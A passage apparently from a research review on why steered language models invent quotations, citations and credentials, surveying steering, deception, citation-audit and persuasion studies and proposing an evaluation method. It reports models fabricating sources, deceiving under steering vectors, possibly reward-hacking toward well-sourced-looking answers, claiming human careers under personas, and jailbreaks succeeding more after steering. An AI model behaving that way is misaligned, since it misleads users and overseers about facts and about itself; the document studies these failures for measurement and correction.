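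They did increase refusals with a vector rotated 15 degrees from the detection direction towards the refusal direction. On subtle inventions such as the "Treaty of Valmora", refusals rose from 13% to 60%, with only one false refusal on 55 questions about real things. It isn't clear that the rotation was responsible, because the final test compared the rotated vector only with the unsteered model. In a smaller trial, the unrotated direction had done almost as well.

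A test on a one-billion-parameter Llama is more relevant to false attribution. By default, the model refused every question about invented entities. When Galeone and colleagues pushed it the opposite way along the rotated direction, it fabricated answers to 80% of a set of 15 such questions, while its answers about real entities didn't get worse. Steering can therefore stop a model from abstaining without an ordinary knowledge test detecting the change. The vector came from words typical of refusals and confident answers, not from anything political.

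Other attempts to correct fabrication have failed. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on trivia questions. Probes could predict wrong answers better than chance in the larger models, but steering each model along its probe's direction, at six strengths, corrected no wrong answers.

That test is demanding because steering can't make a model produce an answer it never learned, and admitting ignorance counted as a failure. Roy and colleagues also edited only one layer at one token. In *Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*, Yang, Qiu and colleagues are more optimistic that steering can reduce hallucination, and they propose training its benefits into the model. They define hallucination as answering wrongly instead of admitting ignorance, so a model can hallucinate less without learning new facts.

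A model can also make false statements when the prompt states the truth. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios that stated a fact and supplied a motive to hide or misrepresent it. Without steering, the average fabrication score was 6.2 out of 100. Steering with a vector from cases where the prompt told the model to lie raised the score to 84.8, and steering with a vector from cases where the model deceived without instruction raised it to 45.9.

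The model didn't need to recall anything in these scenarios, so damaged recall can't explain the increase. A partisan vector with a component along this direction could make a model misreport a source it recalls accurately, though nobody has checked whether partisan vectors have such a component.

Luikham's controls also show that random vectors can change whether a model answers honestly. In scenarios where the unsteered model fabricated an answer, steering against the instructed-deception vector made 97% of the answers honest, but random vectors did the same for 35% on average. Without random controls, researchers could wrongly attribute much of that change to the vector they were testing.

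### Stated confidence and accuracy

False attributions often come with exact figures and no hedging. A possible explanation is that the steering vector makes the model sound more certain. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and another to predict the percentage it would give when asked how confident it was. The two probes' directions were almost perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04.

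Steering along a confidence vector changed the models' stated confidence as intended. On trivia questions, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B stated an average confidence of 48% without steering, 57% at a strength of 0.25 and 88% at 0.75. These strengths are fractions of the typical activation length, so 0.25 is within the range that Tam probably used. The Instruct version already stated 88% confidence without steering, and a strength of 0.25 raised that to 92%.

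In these runs the model only rated its confidence and didn't answer the question. When it did both in one response, the confidence and accuracy directions were largely opposite, with a cosine as low as −0.63. Steering the stated confidence then also reduced accuracy, and more so with stronger steering. Miao and Ungar therefore recommend rating confidence in a separate run, so that steering can't affect the answer.

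A vector that raises confidence could therefore contribute to false attribution by removing hedges such as "reportedly" and by making the content less accurate. The evidence for lower accuracy comes from questions with short, checkable answers, and it might not apply to news-style prose. Giving a percentage when asked is also different from writing in a confident tone.

### Vectors that carry more than their label

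A vector for claiming to be conscious is a good example of unintended content. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) uses one to steer language models. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, followed its method, using a public set of paired answers that either claim consciousness or deny it.

Guan asked the steered models about mental attributes, such as having feelings, and about claims that are plainly false of a language model, such as holding a passport or a driver's licence. On Qwen3.5-9B, the difference between adding and subtracting the vector was 3.5 points on a 0-to-9 scale for the mental attributes and 3.4 for the false claims. General-knowledge accuracy didn't change.

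This likely happened because nearly every pair in the set concerned a mental attribute. In each pair, one answer affirmed something about the model and the other denied it, so the vector captured saying yes to any claim about oneself. Testing the vector only with questions about feelings and awareness would have seemed to confirm the label.

This experiment was exploratory, and Guan doesn't treat it as evidence about how the models normally work. But a passport is similar to the biographical details that steered models have claimed for themselves, such as a birthplace or a decade as a software developer. The experiment is the most direct evidence so far that a vector made for another purpose can make a model accept false claims about itself, although the model rated claims the researcher supplied rather than inventing its own.

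A more systematic way to find unintended content is to build a second vector in the same way for a rival target and compare the two. Xu and Sun (2026) did this in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* for Kantian ethics, which judges an act by the rule it follows, and utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. They made each vector by subtracting a model's activations under a neutral instruction from those under an instruction to apply the framework.

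On new moral dilemmas, telling any of the three models to reason as a Kantian raised its Kantian score and lowered its utilitarian one. The two vectors didn't work well. They changed both scores by about the same amount, and at the lower strength, between a fifth and more than half of the matched pairs produced word-for-word identical answers.

Any two vectors can be split into a part they share, s, and a part that distinguishes them, d:

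Kantian vector = s + d

utilitarian vector = s − d

Only 5–8% of each vector's squared length came from d, the part that differs between them, so the two vectors were about 30 degrees apart. The shared part resembled the effect of asking the model to apply an unnamed ethical framework. Vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone shared much less, and each pushed the text towards its own tone, so the problem doesn't affect every pair of opposites.

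### What the partisan direction contains

Tam examined the party direction more closely than most steering studies do. The probe separated the two parties' tweets much better than the difference of means did, which Tam takes as a sign that partisanship occupies more than one dimension.

That may be right, but the gap could also arise with a single partisan feature. A difference of means works poorly if activations also vary a lot along that direction for unrelated reasons, such as topic or length. A probe can correct for this by putting weight on a feature that is unrelated to party but helps cancel the noise. The extra weight is harmless in classification, but steering with the probe adds some of that unrelated feature to the activation at every edited token.

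To see what the partisan signal consists of, Tam trained a second classifier on sparse autoencoder latents and examined the ten with the largest weights. Five have clear ideological content. One responds to Republican attacks on the administration over tax collection, immigration, censorship and energy, and another to Democratic tweets about voting rights. For each of these two, the 30 tweets that activated it most strongly all came from one party. For each of the other three, at least 28 of the 30 did.

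The other five are harder to interpret. One responds to high-conflict rhetoric, and its top 30 tweets split 16 to 14 between the parties. Tam thinks it made the list because its activity varies so much, not because it favours a side. If the steering vector contains some of this latent, steering could make text more or less combative as well as more partisan.

However, these ten latents come from a separate classifier, so they show which features help predict party but may not show what the steering vector adds. Measuring how far the vector points along each latent's direction would show that more directly. None of the latents Tam describes represents citing sources or recognising names, although such a feature could be among the four left undescribed or among those with smaller weights.

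### The case for and against entanglement

There is good evidence that entanglement is common. Vectors for claiming consciousness and for ethical frameworks both carried a lot of unintended content, and steering one behaviour often changes dozens of others. Models with one billion to 70 billion parameters also have features that affect invention and respond to steering, but these features have not been linked to a political vector. No published study has shown that a stance vector switches off abstention, and the vectors that did reduce abstention came from experiments designed to find features of that kind.

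Tam's own transcripts also contain evidence against the simplest version. Steering left and steering right use the same vector with opposite signs. If the vector contains some tendency to cite sources, the change in citing should be roughly

change in citing = k · α

where α is the steering strength and k is the size of the unintended component. When α changes sign, so does the effect. A component that makes the model cite more when steered right should make it cite less when steered left. Yet the printed outputs often name sources whichever way the model was steered. The same argument applies to familiarity, abstention and confidence.

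That can't settle the matter, because there are so few outputs and no unsteered ones to compare them with. Later layers could also turn a push in either direction into the same behaviour, for instance if they respond to how partisan the text is, regardless of side. That would still be entanglement, but comparing the vector with a citing direction wouldn't reveal it. Fitting a straight line across positive and negative strengths, as Ong and colleagues did for their 67 behaviours, could also miss it, because an increase on both sides can give a slope near zero.

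The other two explanations fit this symmetry more easily. Disruption should harm recall whichever way the vector points. Supporters of both parties quote authorities, so a habit learned from partisan writing would appear on both sides.

Entanglement is more plausible for vectors that contrast a behaviour with neutral text, because this contrast doesn't cancel what the behaviour shares with its rivals. For example, one vector could be made this way for arguing as a Republican and another for arguing as a Democrat. Like the Kantian and utilitarian vectors, they might share a large component, here for arguing a side, and that component could include quoting allies. Tam's direction contrasts the two parties directly, which should remove most of what they share.

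Lu and colleagues pushed models away from their assistant character with a vector that does use a baseline of this kind, an average over other roles. Many of those roles are human, so a push towards that average could easily include a tendency to claim a name, a birthplace and a career. Entanglement therefore explains claimed credentials better than it explains the partisan quotations.

Familiarity is a poor explanation for most of those quotations in any case. The experiments on abstention put an unfamiliar name in the question and tested whether the model would write about it anyway. In Tam's political examples, the model supplied the names itself, and most belonged to real people and organisations that it identified correctly. A known-entity latent should already be active for Barack Obama without any steering. The model lacked Obama's exact words, and none of these experiments measures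 whether a model can detect that it has information about a speaker but not the quotation.

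## Invented sources without steering: prompts, training and persuasion

According to the learned-association explanation, the invented quotations in Tam's transcripts are ordinary text prediction. Steering moves the model towards partisan writing, which often contains quotations, bylines and studies. When one of these is likely to come next, the model writes the most likely words for it, whether or not it can recall a real source.

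If that is right, a prompt that asks for the same stance should produce about as many invented sources as steering does. Plenty of evidence shows that prompts and ordinary training can make models invent sources, but there is much less evidence that taking a stance is enough.

Models are trained on some partisan writing. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the training data of three open models and classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Between 4.5% and 6.2% of the documents from the first phase of training leaned left or right. On eight policy issues, the positions in the data correlated strongly with the positions the models took (0.88), but a correlation across eight issues can't establish a cause. Models may plausibly pick up the habit of quoting allies along with the opinions,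 but the study didn't test this or measure how often partisan documents do it.

### How often unsteered models invent references

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* provides the broadest recent figures. For this paper, the engineer M.Z. Naser asked ten commercial models for papers on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and language AI. Some prompts asked for the most influential papers and others for recent advances, and each model answered every prompt three times. Naser told the models to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers they were confident existed, two instructions that conflict when a model is confident of fewer than eight.

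Software searched three databases for the closest match to each of the 69,557 citations and scored the match from 0 to 100, with 60% of the weight on the title. Naser counted every citation that scored below 80 as a hallucination. By that rule, hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

The rule is probably too strict. More than half of the "hallucinated" citations scored between 65 and 79. Another model searched the web for 75 citations from that band and found that 71 were real. With the cut-off at 65, the rates range from 9.3% to 23.8%, and the overall rate falls from 42% to about 17%. Only 6% of the citations that failed the stricter test bore no resemblance to any indexed work. Most of the others look like real works with altered details.

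The rates are also lower because, in part of the test, the models only had to choose papers from a list of real ones. When they had to recall papers from memory, the rates under the strict rule were 55.0% for influential papers and 74.1% for recent ones.

Some of Naser's results fit the idea that a request creates a gap and the model fills it as well as its memory allows. By the strict rule, the models' failure rate was highest in structural engineering (50.1%) and lowest in language AI (26.6%), which probably has far more text online. The invented references also varied from run to run. Titles that a model gave in only one of its three answers matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% for titles it repeated.

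Naser concludes that models don't invent citations unless asked for them, because 3,030 answers in a control condition contained no citations. But the prompts in that condition told the models not to cite anyone, so the result mainly shows that they followed the instruction. The audit has no condition like Tam's, where the prompts neither requested nor forbade sources.

The audit also left out the largest models, and all ten it tested are now well behind the best. Newer models don't always do better, though. By the strict rule, GPT-5-mini improved greatly on GPT-4o-mini, which had a rate of 45.3%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than Haiku 3.5, at 48.8%.

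### Does training encourage fake citations?

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tracks invented citations through the stages of training. Reward hacking means scoring well on a stand-in for a goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Here the stand-in would be an answer that looks well sourced. The author, Zain Naboulsi, registered the predictions before querying any model.

Naboulsi compared saved versions of three model families at four stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, the model after preference optimisation, and the final release. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy example answers, and preference optimisation trains it to favour the better answer in a pair. In two of the families, the final release has also had reinforcement learning. One family starts from the same base model as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Tam steered.

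Each version answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions called for well-known sources, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct source. The obscure questions were meant to show whether a model invents sources because it can't recall real ones or because training rewards it for doing so. A model is unlikely to have memorised a paper with fewer than 50 citations, so if poor recall were the only cause, it should behave similarly on the obscure questions and those with no correct source. Naboulsi predicted that if training rewards invented sources, they should increase most steeply on the obscure questions, where the incentive to invent a source is strongest.

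On the obscure questions, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final versions. But fabrication increased about as much on the well-known questions, so the prediction of a larger increase on obscure questions failed. The test had only a 73% chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. After Naboulsi added three more models, which raised that chance to 83%, the estimated increase was slightly larger on the well-known questions.

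Most of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, after which the odds of a fabricated citation were about 10 times as high as in the base models. They were 17 times as high after preference optimisation and in the final versions. This favours learned association over reward hacking, because supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers and doesn't reward it for impressing a rater. A model can learn to imitate how a sourced answer looks without becoming able to find real sources.

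The base models' rate was low, however, because they rarely cited anything. They produced a citation in only 5% to 21% of their answers, compared with 76% to 84% for the final versions.

Changing only the prompt gave the clearest result. When Naboulsi asked for at least two citations, the share of answers with a fabricated one rose from 34.2% to 73.7% in the fine-tuned models. A request for a longer answer that didn't mention sources raised it only to about 45%, so length isn't the main reason. In the three original base models, the same request reduced fabrication, mostly because they stopped citing. In a fourth base model, Qwen2.5-72B, the share rose from 47.8% to 71.7%, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

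Much of this effect came from citing more often. In the larger set of models, adjusting for the number of citations cut the odds ratio for the difference between fine-tuned and base models from 6.75 to 2.28. Naboulsi also trained a simple classifier to pick the fine-tuned model's answer using only how the citations looked. It was right 86% of the time, but did little better than chance when both answers had the same number of citations. A careless rater might likewise reward answers with more citations, but the study didn't change any model's reward, so it can't show that this happened in training. Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", because a model that simply follows instructions would also invent sources when asked for ones it can't recall.

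In the 8-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on activations at citation tokens separated fabricated citations from real ones on new questions, with an AUC of 0.886. A probe trained on true and false statements did no better than chance. The model's activations therefore contain some information about which citations are fake, but this doesn't stop the model from writing them.

The exact percentages are uncertain. In a hand-checked sample, the language model that judged the citations caught 78% of the fakes, and 78% of the citations it called fake were fake. One person labeled the whole sample. The judge never recorded false claims attributed to real sources, so the study measures only sources that don't exist. Most of Tam's examples attribute doubtful words to real people, and neither this study nor Naser's audit gives a rate for that.

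### When chatbots argue for a side

Experiments on political persuasion are closer to Tam's setting, because the models had to take a stance. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models that argued for assigned positions on 707 issues with nearly 77,000 adults in Britain. The researchers measured how much each conversation changed people's opinions, then used a language model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims. The accuracy scores from this model correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

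The researchers varied the persuasion strategy in the prompt and also tried several kinds of training. The most persuasive prompt, which asked for facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that just told the model to be persuasive.

| What the researchers compared | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
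| Information prompt or other prompts, GPT-4o from March 2025 | Higher | From 78% to 62% |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 or from August 2024 | Up 3.5 points | Down 12.5 points |
| Llama models with or without a system that picks the most persuasive of several replies | Up 2.3 points | Down 2.2 points |
| Llama models with or without fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | No clear change | Up 4.9 points |
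| Llama 3.1 405B told to use fabricated information or given the usual information prompt | No clear change | Down 2.5 points |

Models were usually less accurate when they were more persuasive. In the most persuasive combinations, they made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced more than six false claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

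The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. Telling a model to fabricate made it less accurate but no more persuasive, and Hackenburg and colleagues found no link between inaccurate claims and persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. The models seem to have made false claims because they had to produce many claims and ran short of true ones. Asking for citations had a similar effect, since it also required more than the models could recall.

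Every persuading model argued for an assigned position, whichever prompt it had, but GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 16 points depending on whether the prompt asked for evidence. Asking for evidence therefore affects accuracy a great deal even when the model is already arguing for a side. The effect of taking a side remains unknown, because the reported accuracy figures don't include models that discussed the same issues neutrally. The fact-checkers also scored claims, not attributions, so they might have passed a correct statistic credited to the wrong institute.

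People who want to persuade still have good reason to ask models for information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models using the same information strategy with elite competitive debaters, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more. The models wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. A campaign that wants the full advantage will therefore want long replies full of claims, and the claims in such replies were less reliable in the earlier study.

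### Choosing sources for each side

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, describe how a model can favour a side without stating an opinion. Five of the 38 techniques they list concern sourcing and authority. A model can quote mostly one side's experts. It can call an ally a "respected analyst" and an opponent a "partisan blogger", or give a partisan think tank's neutral-sounding name without saying where it stands. It can credit an opinion to unnamed experts, present a fringe view as equal to a consensus, or present a partisan view as one everyone shares. It can also write that allies "note" things and opponents "claim" them.

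Some of these five techniques appear in Tam's transcripts, though none of them involves inventing a source. The unnamed "public-health advocates" in one ablated output are an example of vague sourcing. The contrast between the Economic Policy Institute and the Cato Institute is selective sourcing, which would be slanted even if both studies were real.

To measure the slant, Phan and colleagues gave models matching requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A judge compared the two answers for differences in rhetoric. On a scale where 100% means even treatment, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, and the best commercial model they tested, Grok 4.1 Fast, scored 47.4%. Unsteered models do write differently about the two sides, but the score combines all 38 techniques, so it doesn't show how much of the difference involves sources.

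The training data might add a further asymmetry. Ceron and colleagues found 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning documents as right-leaning ones in the first phase of training, and more than six times as many in one later set. If a model was trained on less right-leaning text, it may reproduce fewer real right-wing quotations and invent more. Tam's printed examples are loosely consistent with this, since the one verified statistic came from leftward steering and the rightward outputs named sources more often, but with five outputs on each side, that could easily be chance.

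### Credentials claimed under a prompt

A prompt can also make a model claim a career. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, gave 16 open models the role of a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician. Each model answered four questions about its expertise, starting with "How did you acquire your knowledge?" The models acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers when they had no role or the role of an AI assistant, but in 36.2% when they had a professional role. Some described medical school and surgical residencies.

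The share ranged by role from 24.0% for the neurosurgeon to 60.1% for the financial adviser. The neurosurgeon prompt described a renowned doctor with 25 years of experience, while the adviser prompt mentioned helping hundreds of clients, so the wording may matter as much as the profession.

These rates don't measure how often the models invented credentials, because an answer that doesn't mention being an AI may claim no particular training, and the prompts supplied part of the biography. Still, the models added details that no prompt contained. Qwen similarly added a name when Lu and colleagues steered it away from its assistant character. Without steering, Qwen kept its own name in that test, but its prompt only called it a debugger. A fuller biography in the prompt may have some of the same effect as steering.

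In Diep's second experiment, adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised disclosure in the neurosurgeon role from 22.7% to 66.6%, while a general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. This suggests that the models could represent what they were but were continuing the role. Naboulsi found a comparable effect on citations. When a prompt said that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with any citation fell from 68% to 32%.

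### Can one invented source lead to another?

Everything a model writes becomes input for the next word, so an invented source could also make the following sentences worse. Suppose the model has just written that Medicare for All would be a nightmare for taxpayers and added "says Rep. Mo Brooks". The text now reads like a news story, and news stories tend to quote several people. It may also contain an invented figure, such as a 20–30% tax rise, that the model can repeat or explain in later sentences. The model might then invent something else even without further steering.

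Suppose, for illustration, that each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an invented source until the first one appears, and a 20% chance afterwards. An answer of ten sentences would then contain 0.8 invented sources on average, compared with 0.5 if the chance stayed at 5%. In both cases, 40% of answers would contain at least one, so the hypothesis predicts that inventions cluster in the same answers. Clustering alone wouldn't prove it, because some prompts resemble news stories more than others and would lead to more sources from the start. A better test would insert an invented quotation into some answers and the same claim without a source into others, then compare how the model continues.

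The closest evidence is a benchmark from June 2026, *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) gave seven models true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. Each claim appeared both without a citation and with a real or fabricated one. Adding either kind of citation raised the hallucination rate in all seven models, averaged over true and false claims.

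The worst combination was a true claim with a fake citation, which raised the rate by 3 to 22 points. The rate rose most in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the model Tam steered, where it reached 44%. The cited journal's prestige made almost no difference, so the models apparently responded more to the presence of a citation than to its standing.

Separating the true claims from the false ones weakens this apparent support for the hypothesis. With a fake citation attached, Llama, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini made more errors on true claims but fewer on false ones, where their error rates fell by 7 to 14 points. This suggests that the citation made these models more likely to reject any claim it accompanied, and a model that responds this way probably won't build a longer fiction on the claim. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, which fits the hypothesis better,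 although the increase on false claims was under 5 points.

The user also supplied the citations, and the models had to respond to a claim. A model continuing its own news story may treat an earlier quotation differently. The benchmark shows that a citation changes what a model writes next, but whether it leads the model to invent more is still a guess.

### Is taking a stance enough?

Learned association explains why Tam's outputs are fluent and why their sources often suit the side the model is steered toward. It also predicts that the model will invent sources whether it is steered left or right. The Jonathan Turley byline is less of a problem for this explanation than for the others, because a byline usually follows a headline with or without steering.

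The evidence establishes that a demand for sources or a human biography can lead models to invent material without steering, but not that a political position creates such a demand by itself. In the citation studies, the researchers asked for papers or legal cases. In the persuasion study, accuracy fell most clearly when the prompt asked for evidence, and in Diep's study the prompt assigned a human biography. Tam's prompts did not ask for papers, legal cases or evidence, and they did not assign a biography.

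Two of Tam's outputs offer a small test of learned association, because the text took the position opposite to the steering. If learned association explains the invented sources, they should suit the position in the text. The health organisations do, because they appeared in text against repealing Obamacare. Barack Obama fits less well, because the model quoted him against enlarging the Supreme Court, where Republicans were the more obvious opponents. He suited the steering better than the argument. Perhaps the vector made Democratic names more likely, or perhaps a Democrat who breaks with the party makes a better news story.

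Nobody appears to have published the decisive comparison, which would ask an unsteered model to take the same stance and count the sources it invents. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compares steering with prompting on persona traits, and its best steering method outperformed prompting in all three models. Both this comparison and Bas and Novak's measure how well each method brings out a behaviour, not whether the sources in the answers exist.

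If the prompted model invented about as many sources as the steered one, learned association would be the simplest explanation, and any partisan use of the model would carry the same danger, steered or not. If it invented far fewer, steering might be adding something, but the difference could also come from genre. A prompted chatbot usually writes an essay in its own voice, while Tam's steered model often wrote news copy, which has more places for a congressman's quotation, regardless of what the model can recall.

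## Measuring invented authority in a steering evaluation

An experimenter has to count invented sources under both steering and stance to learn which one causes them. Most steering studies check only that the text is still readable or that the model still scores well on standard tests, and a model can pass both checks while inventing quotations from senators.

### What the usual checks miss

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, July 2026) used a typical readability check. The study compared the activations researchers use to build steering vectors and found that the best ones come from just before a model produces the target behaviour. A judge model counted a steered answer as a success if it showed the behaviour and was still normal, readable text. One target behaviour was nonsense. In the paper's illustrations, advice to start the day with a cup of moonlight is a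 success, and "banana banana banana" is a failure.

That check suited a study of how well steering vectors work because it excluded incoherent text, but false statements in fluent prose, such as the Mo Brooks quotation, would easily pass it.

A multiple-choice score can't measure invented authority, because the model only picks a letter and has no chance to name a source. Goyal and Daumé separate three things that steering should leave unchanged: general abilities, behaviours closely related to the target, and those related behaviours under difficult conditions. In one experiment, they steered models to refuse fewer harmless requests. The models usually kept their general knowledge and still refused most plainly harmful requests, but jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) worked more often.

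The matching tests for false attribution would be a general-knowledge exam, direct questions about who said what, and free text in which the model argues a case. Only the free text resembles the setting where Tam found invented quotations.

### Choosing prompts and generating text

How often a model cites depends heavily on the prompt, so the evaluation needs prompts that invite sources to different degrees:

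- requests for sources, such as "Give two studies on the effects of a $15 minimum wage"
- unfinished headlines, such as "Medicare for All would"
- ordinary questions on the same issues that don't mention sources
- questions with no political content and no assigned role, such as why a script keeps crashing

The last group can show whether a steered model claims a career unprompted. Prompts that don't invite sources should not mention them at all, because forbidding citations, as the control in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* did, tests whether the model follows instructions.

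Every run should use the same prompts, chat format, sampling settings and length limit, with no web access. The limit has to be long enough for the model to name a source. *STEERCHECK* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, August 2026), a method for auditing steering experiments, stopped answers at 64 tokens, and more than 97% of them reached that limit. That was enough to see whether a model corrected a user's mistake, but it would cut many news stories off before the second quotation. Several hundred tokens would be safer.

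The experimenter should also choose the steering strength on a separate set of prompts. Ye and colleagues reported the best score from a grid of layers and strengths, and they acknowledge that this may overstate what one preselected setting would achieve. The main comparisons held when they chose the settings on some questions and tested them on others.

### Finding every attribution

The next step is to list every statement that credits a person, publication or institution, and any credentials the model claims for itself. Each entry should record the source, the claim, whether the text presents the claim as a direct quotation, and which of the five kinds of attribution it is.

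Software that looks for academic references will miss most invented authority. For answers that were not supposed to contain citations, the parser in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* required at least two of three signs: an author with a year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) or a volume and page number. The attribution "Says Rep. Mo Brooks (R-AL)" has none of these, and the parser would probably have found nothing in any of the political outputs Tam printed.

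A language model can extract attributions from ordinary prose, though its list needs checking. In *BAIT*, Fettach and De Bie (2026) asked six models to find passages in 50 news articles that exploit readers' biases, including undue trust in authority. The models marked appeals to authority in 30 articles on average, compared with 19 in the human labels. Across nine kinds of bias, the passages marked by the best model had an overlap score of 0.22 with the human labels, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.50 between two people.

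Extracting attributions should be easier than the task in *BAIT*, which counted an expert's quotation only if the expert's standing took the place of evidence. That is hard to judge, and many of the wrongly marked passages did look like appeals to authority. An attribution extractor should mark those passages. It should mark too much rather than too little, because a later check can discard a sentence that credits nobody but can't restore one that the extractor missed. To estimate how many attributions it misses, people should read a random sample of complete answers.

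### Does the source exist?

Software can look up academic references in databases such as Crossref, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tested five such tools on 104 references from three documents. Thirty-three of the references had problems and the other 71 were sound.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
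|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The tools that caught nearly every problem also flagged about half of the valid references. Some errors arose because the software misread PDF files, which wouldn't happen with plain text from a model. Others came from gaps in the databases, which would still cause errors when checking a model's text.

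Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, did better with a system that searches the web first, then scholarly sites if the web results aren't enough. On references from real manuscripts and scholarly records, it missed 23 of 467 bad ones and wrongly flagged 149 of 2,889 good ones, about 5% of each.

Error rates can vary widely between sets of references. In the same study, GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the good references in a set taken from official bibliographic records, but 48% of those in the set from real manuscripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 94% of the good references in the first set and 26% in the second. An experimenter therefore has to measure the error rate on the steered model's own references instead of relying on a published one.

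The rule for matching citations to real sources also matters. Shi and colleagues require a close match on the title, accept different ways of writing an author's name, and allow the venue and year to differ between a preprint and its published version. Ansari likewise recommends confirming that all the details point to the same real source.

A single score that adds up points for each detail of a citation can pass a fabricated citation or fail a real one. Under the scoring in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, a citation with a real title, the right year and entirely invented authors would reach the pass mark of 80, because the authors count for only 20 points.

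The book title that Tam's model credited to Wilfred McClay shows the opposite error. A person would recognise "Land of the Free: What Keeps Us Together in a Century of Division" as an altered version of McClay's *Land of Hope*, but the two full titles share only 3 of their 19 distinct words. Even with full marks for the author, the invented title would score about 29 without a year, in the range Naser describes as having no detectable resemblance to any indexed work.

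A failed search doesn't prove that a source is invented. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) uses "fabricated" for references that couldn't be verified in four indexes after manual review, and acknowledges that these could include real works that aren't indexed. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 references with the lowest matching scores, 8 turned out to be real. The problem is probably worse for partisan text, which tends to cite think-tank reports, trade books and newspaper columns. For these, the checker should search the think tank's publication list, a library catalogue or the newspaper's archive.

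Finding a title in another paper's bibliography doesn't prove that the work exists, either. Badalova and Mayr cite an audit in *The Lancet* that found a fabricated reference in about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Relying on bibliographies shouldn't cause many errors, because the biomedical study found that models rarely reproduced fabrications already in the literature, but the checker should still find the work itself.

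### Did the source say it?

None of the tools above is designed to check whether a real source supports the claim. Someone has to open the cited study and look for the figure or, for an endorsement, find the organisation's own statement on the issue.

Quotations take longer to check. A checker can search for the exact words, then for a shorter distinctive phrase, and then for the occasion the model named, such as an interview or a fundraiser. The checker can then look through the speaker's press releases, official records of debates and broadcast transcripts. It helps to record separately whether the person held the position and whether the words can be traced. For example, Harry Reid opposed repealing Obamacare, but Tam couldn't trace the words the model attributed to him.

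A failed search is stronger evidence that a quotation is invented when archives cover the speaker well. An experimenter can measure how often checkers find real quotations by mixing some from the same people into the checkers' list. Suppose checkers find 95% of Obama's real quotations but only 40% of those from a little-known congressman, and that half of the model's quotations from each are invented. After a failed search, the chance that the quotation is invented is about 95% for Obama and 63% for the congressman.

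Checkers need only three labels: supported, fabricated and unverifiable. "Fabricated" should require positive evidence, for example that the full transcript of the named interview doesn't contain the quoted words, or that the association took the opposite position. Anything else the checkers can't confirm is unverifiable. The experimenter can then calculate the results twice, once counting the unverifiable cases as real and once counting them as fabricated. If the conclusion changes, the checking wasn't good enough to support it.

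Self-claimed careers need no search, since a language model hasn't had one.

### Validating a judge model against people

A full evaluation produces thousands of attributions, so a language model with web search would have to label most of them while people check a sample. Studies usually report how often the people and the model agree. In Ye and colleagues' study, people who didn't know which method had produced an answer agreed with the model judge 87% of the time overall, and between 82% and 92% on individual tasks.

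A high agreement rate can be misleading when one label is rare. If 20% of attributions are fabricated, a judge that never reports a fabrication will agree with people 80% of the time. Two separate rates are more useful. Sensitivity is the share of fabricated attributions that the judge catches, and specificity is the share of genuine ones that it accepts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these rates to correct a judge's figures:

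corrected share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

They apply the formula to the share of correct answers, but it works equally well for the share of fabricated attributions.

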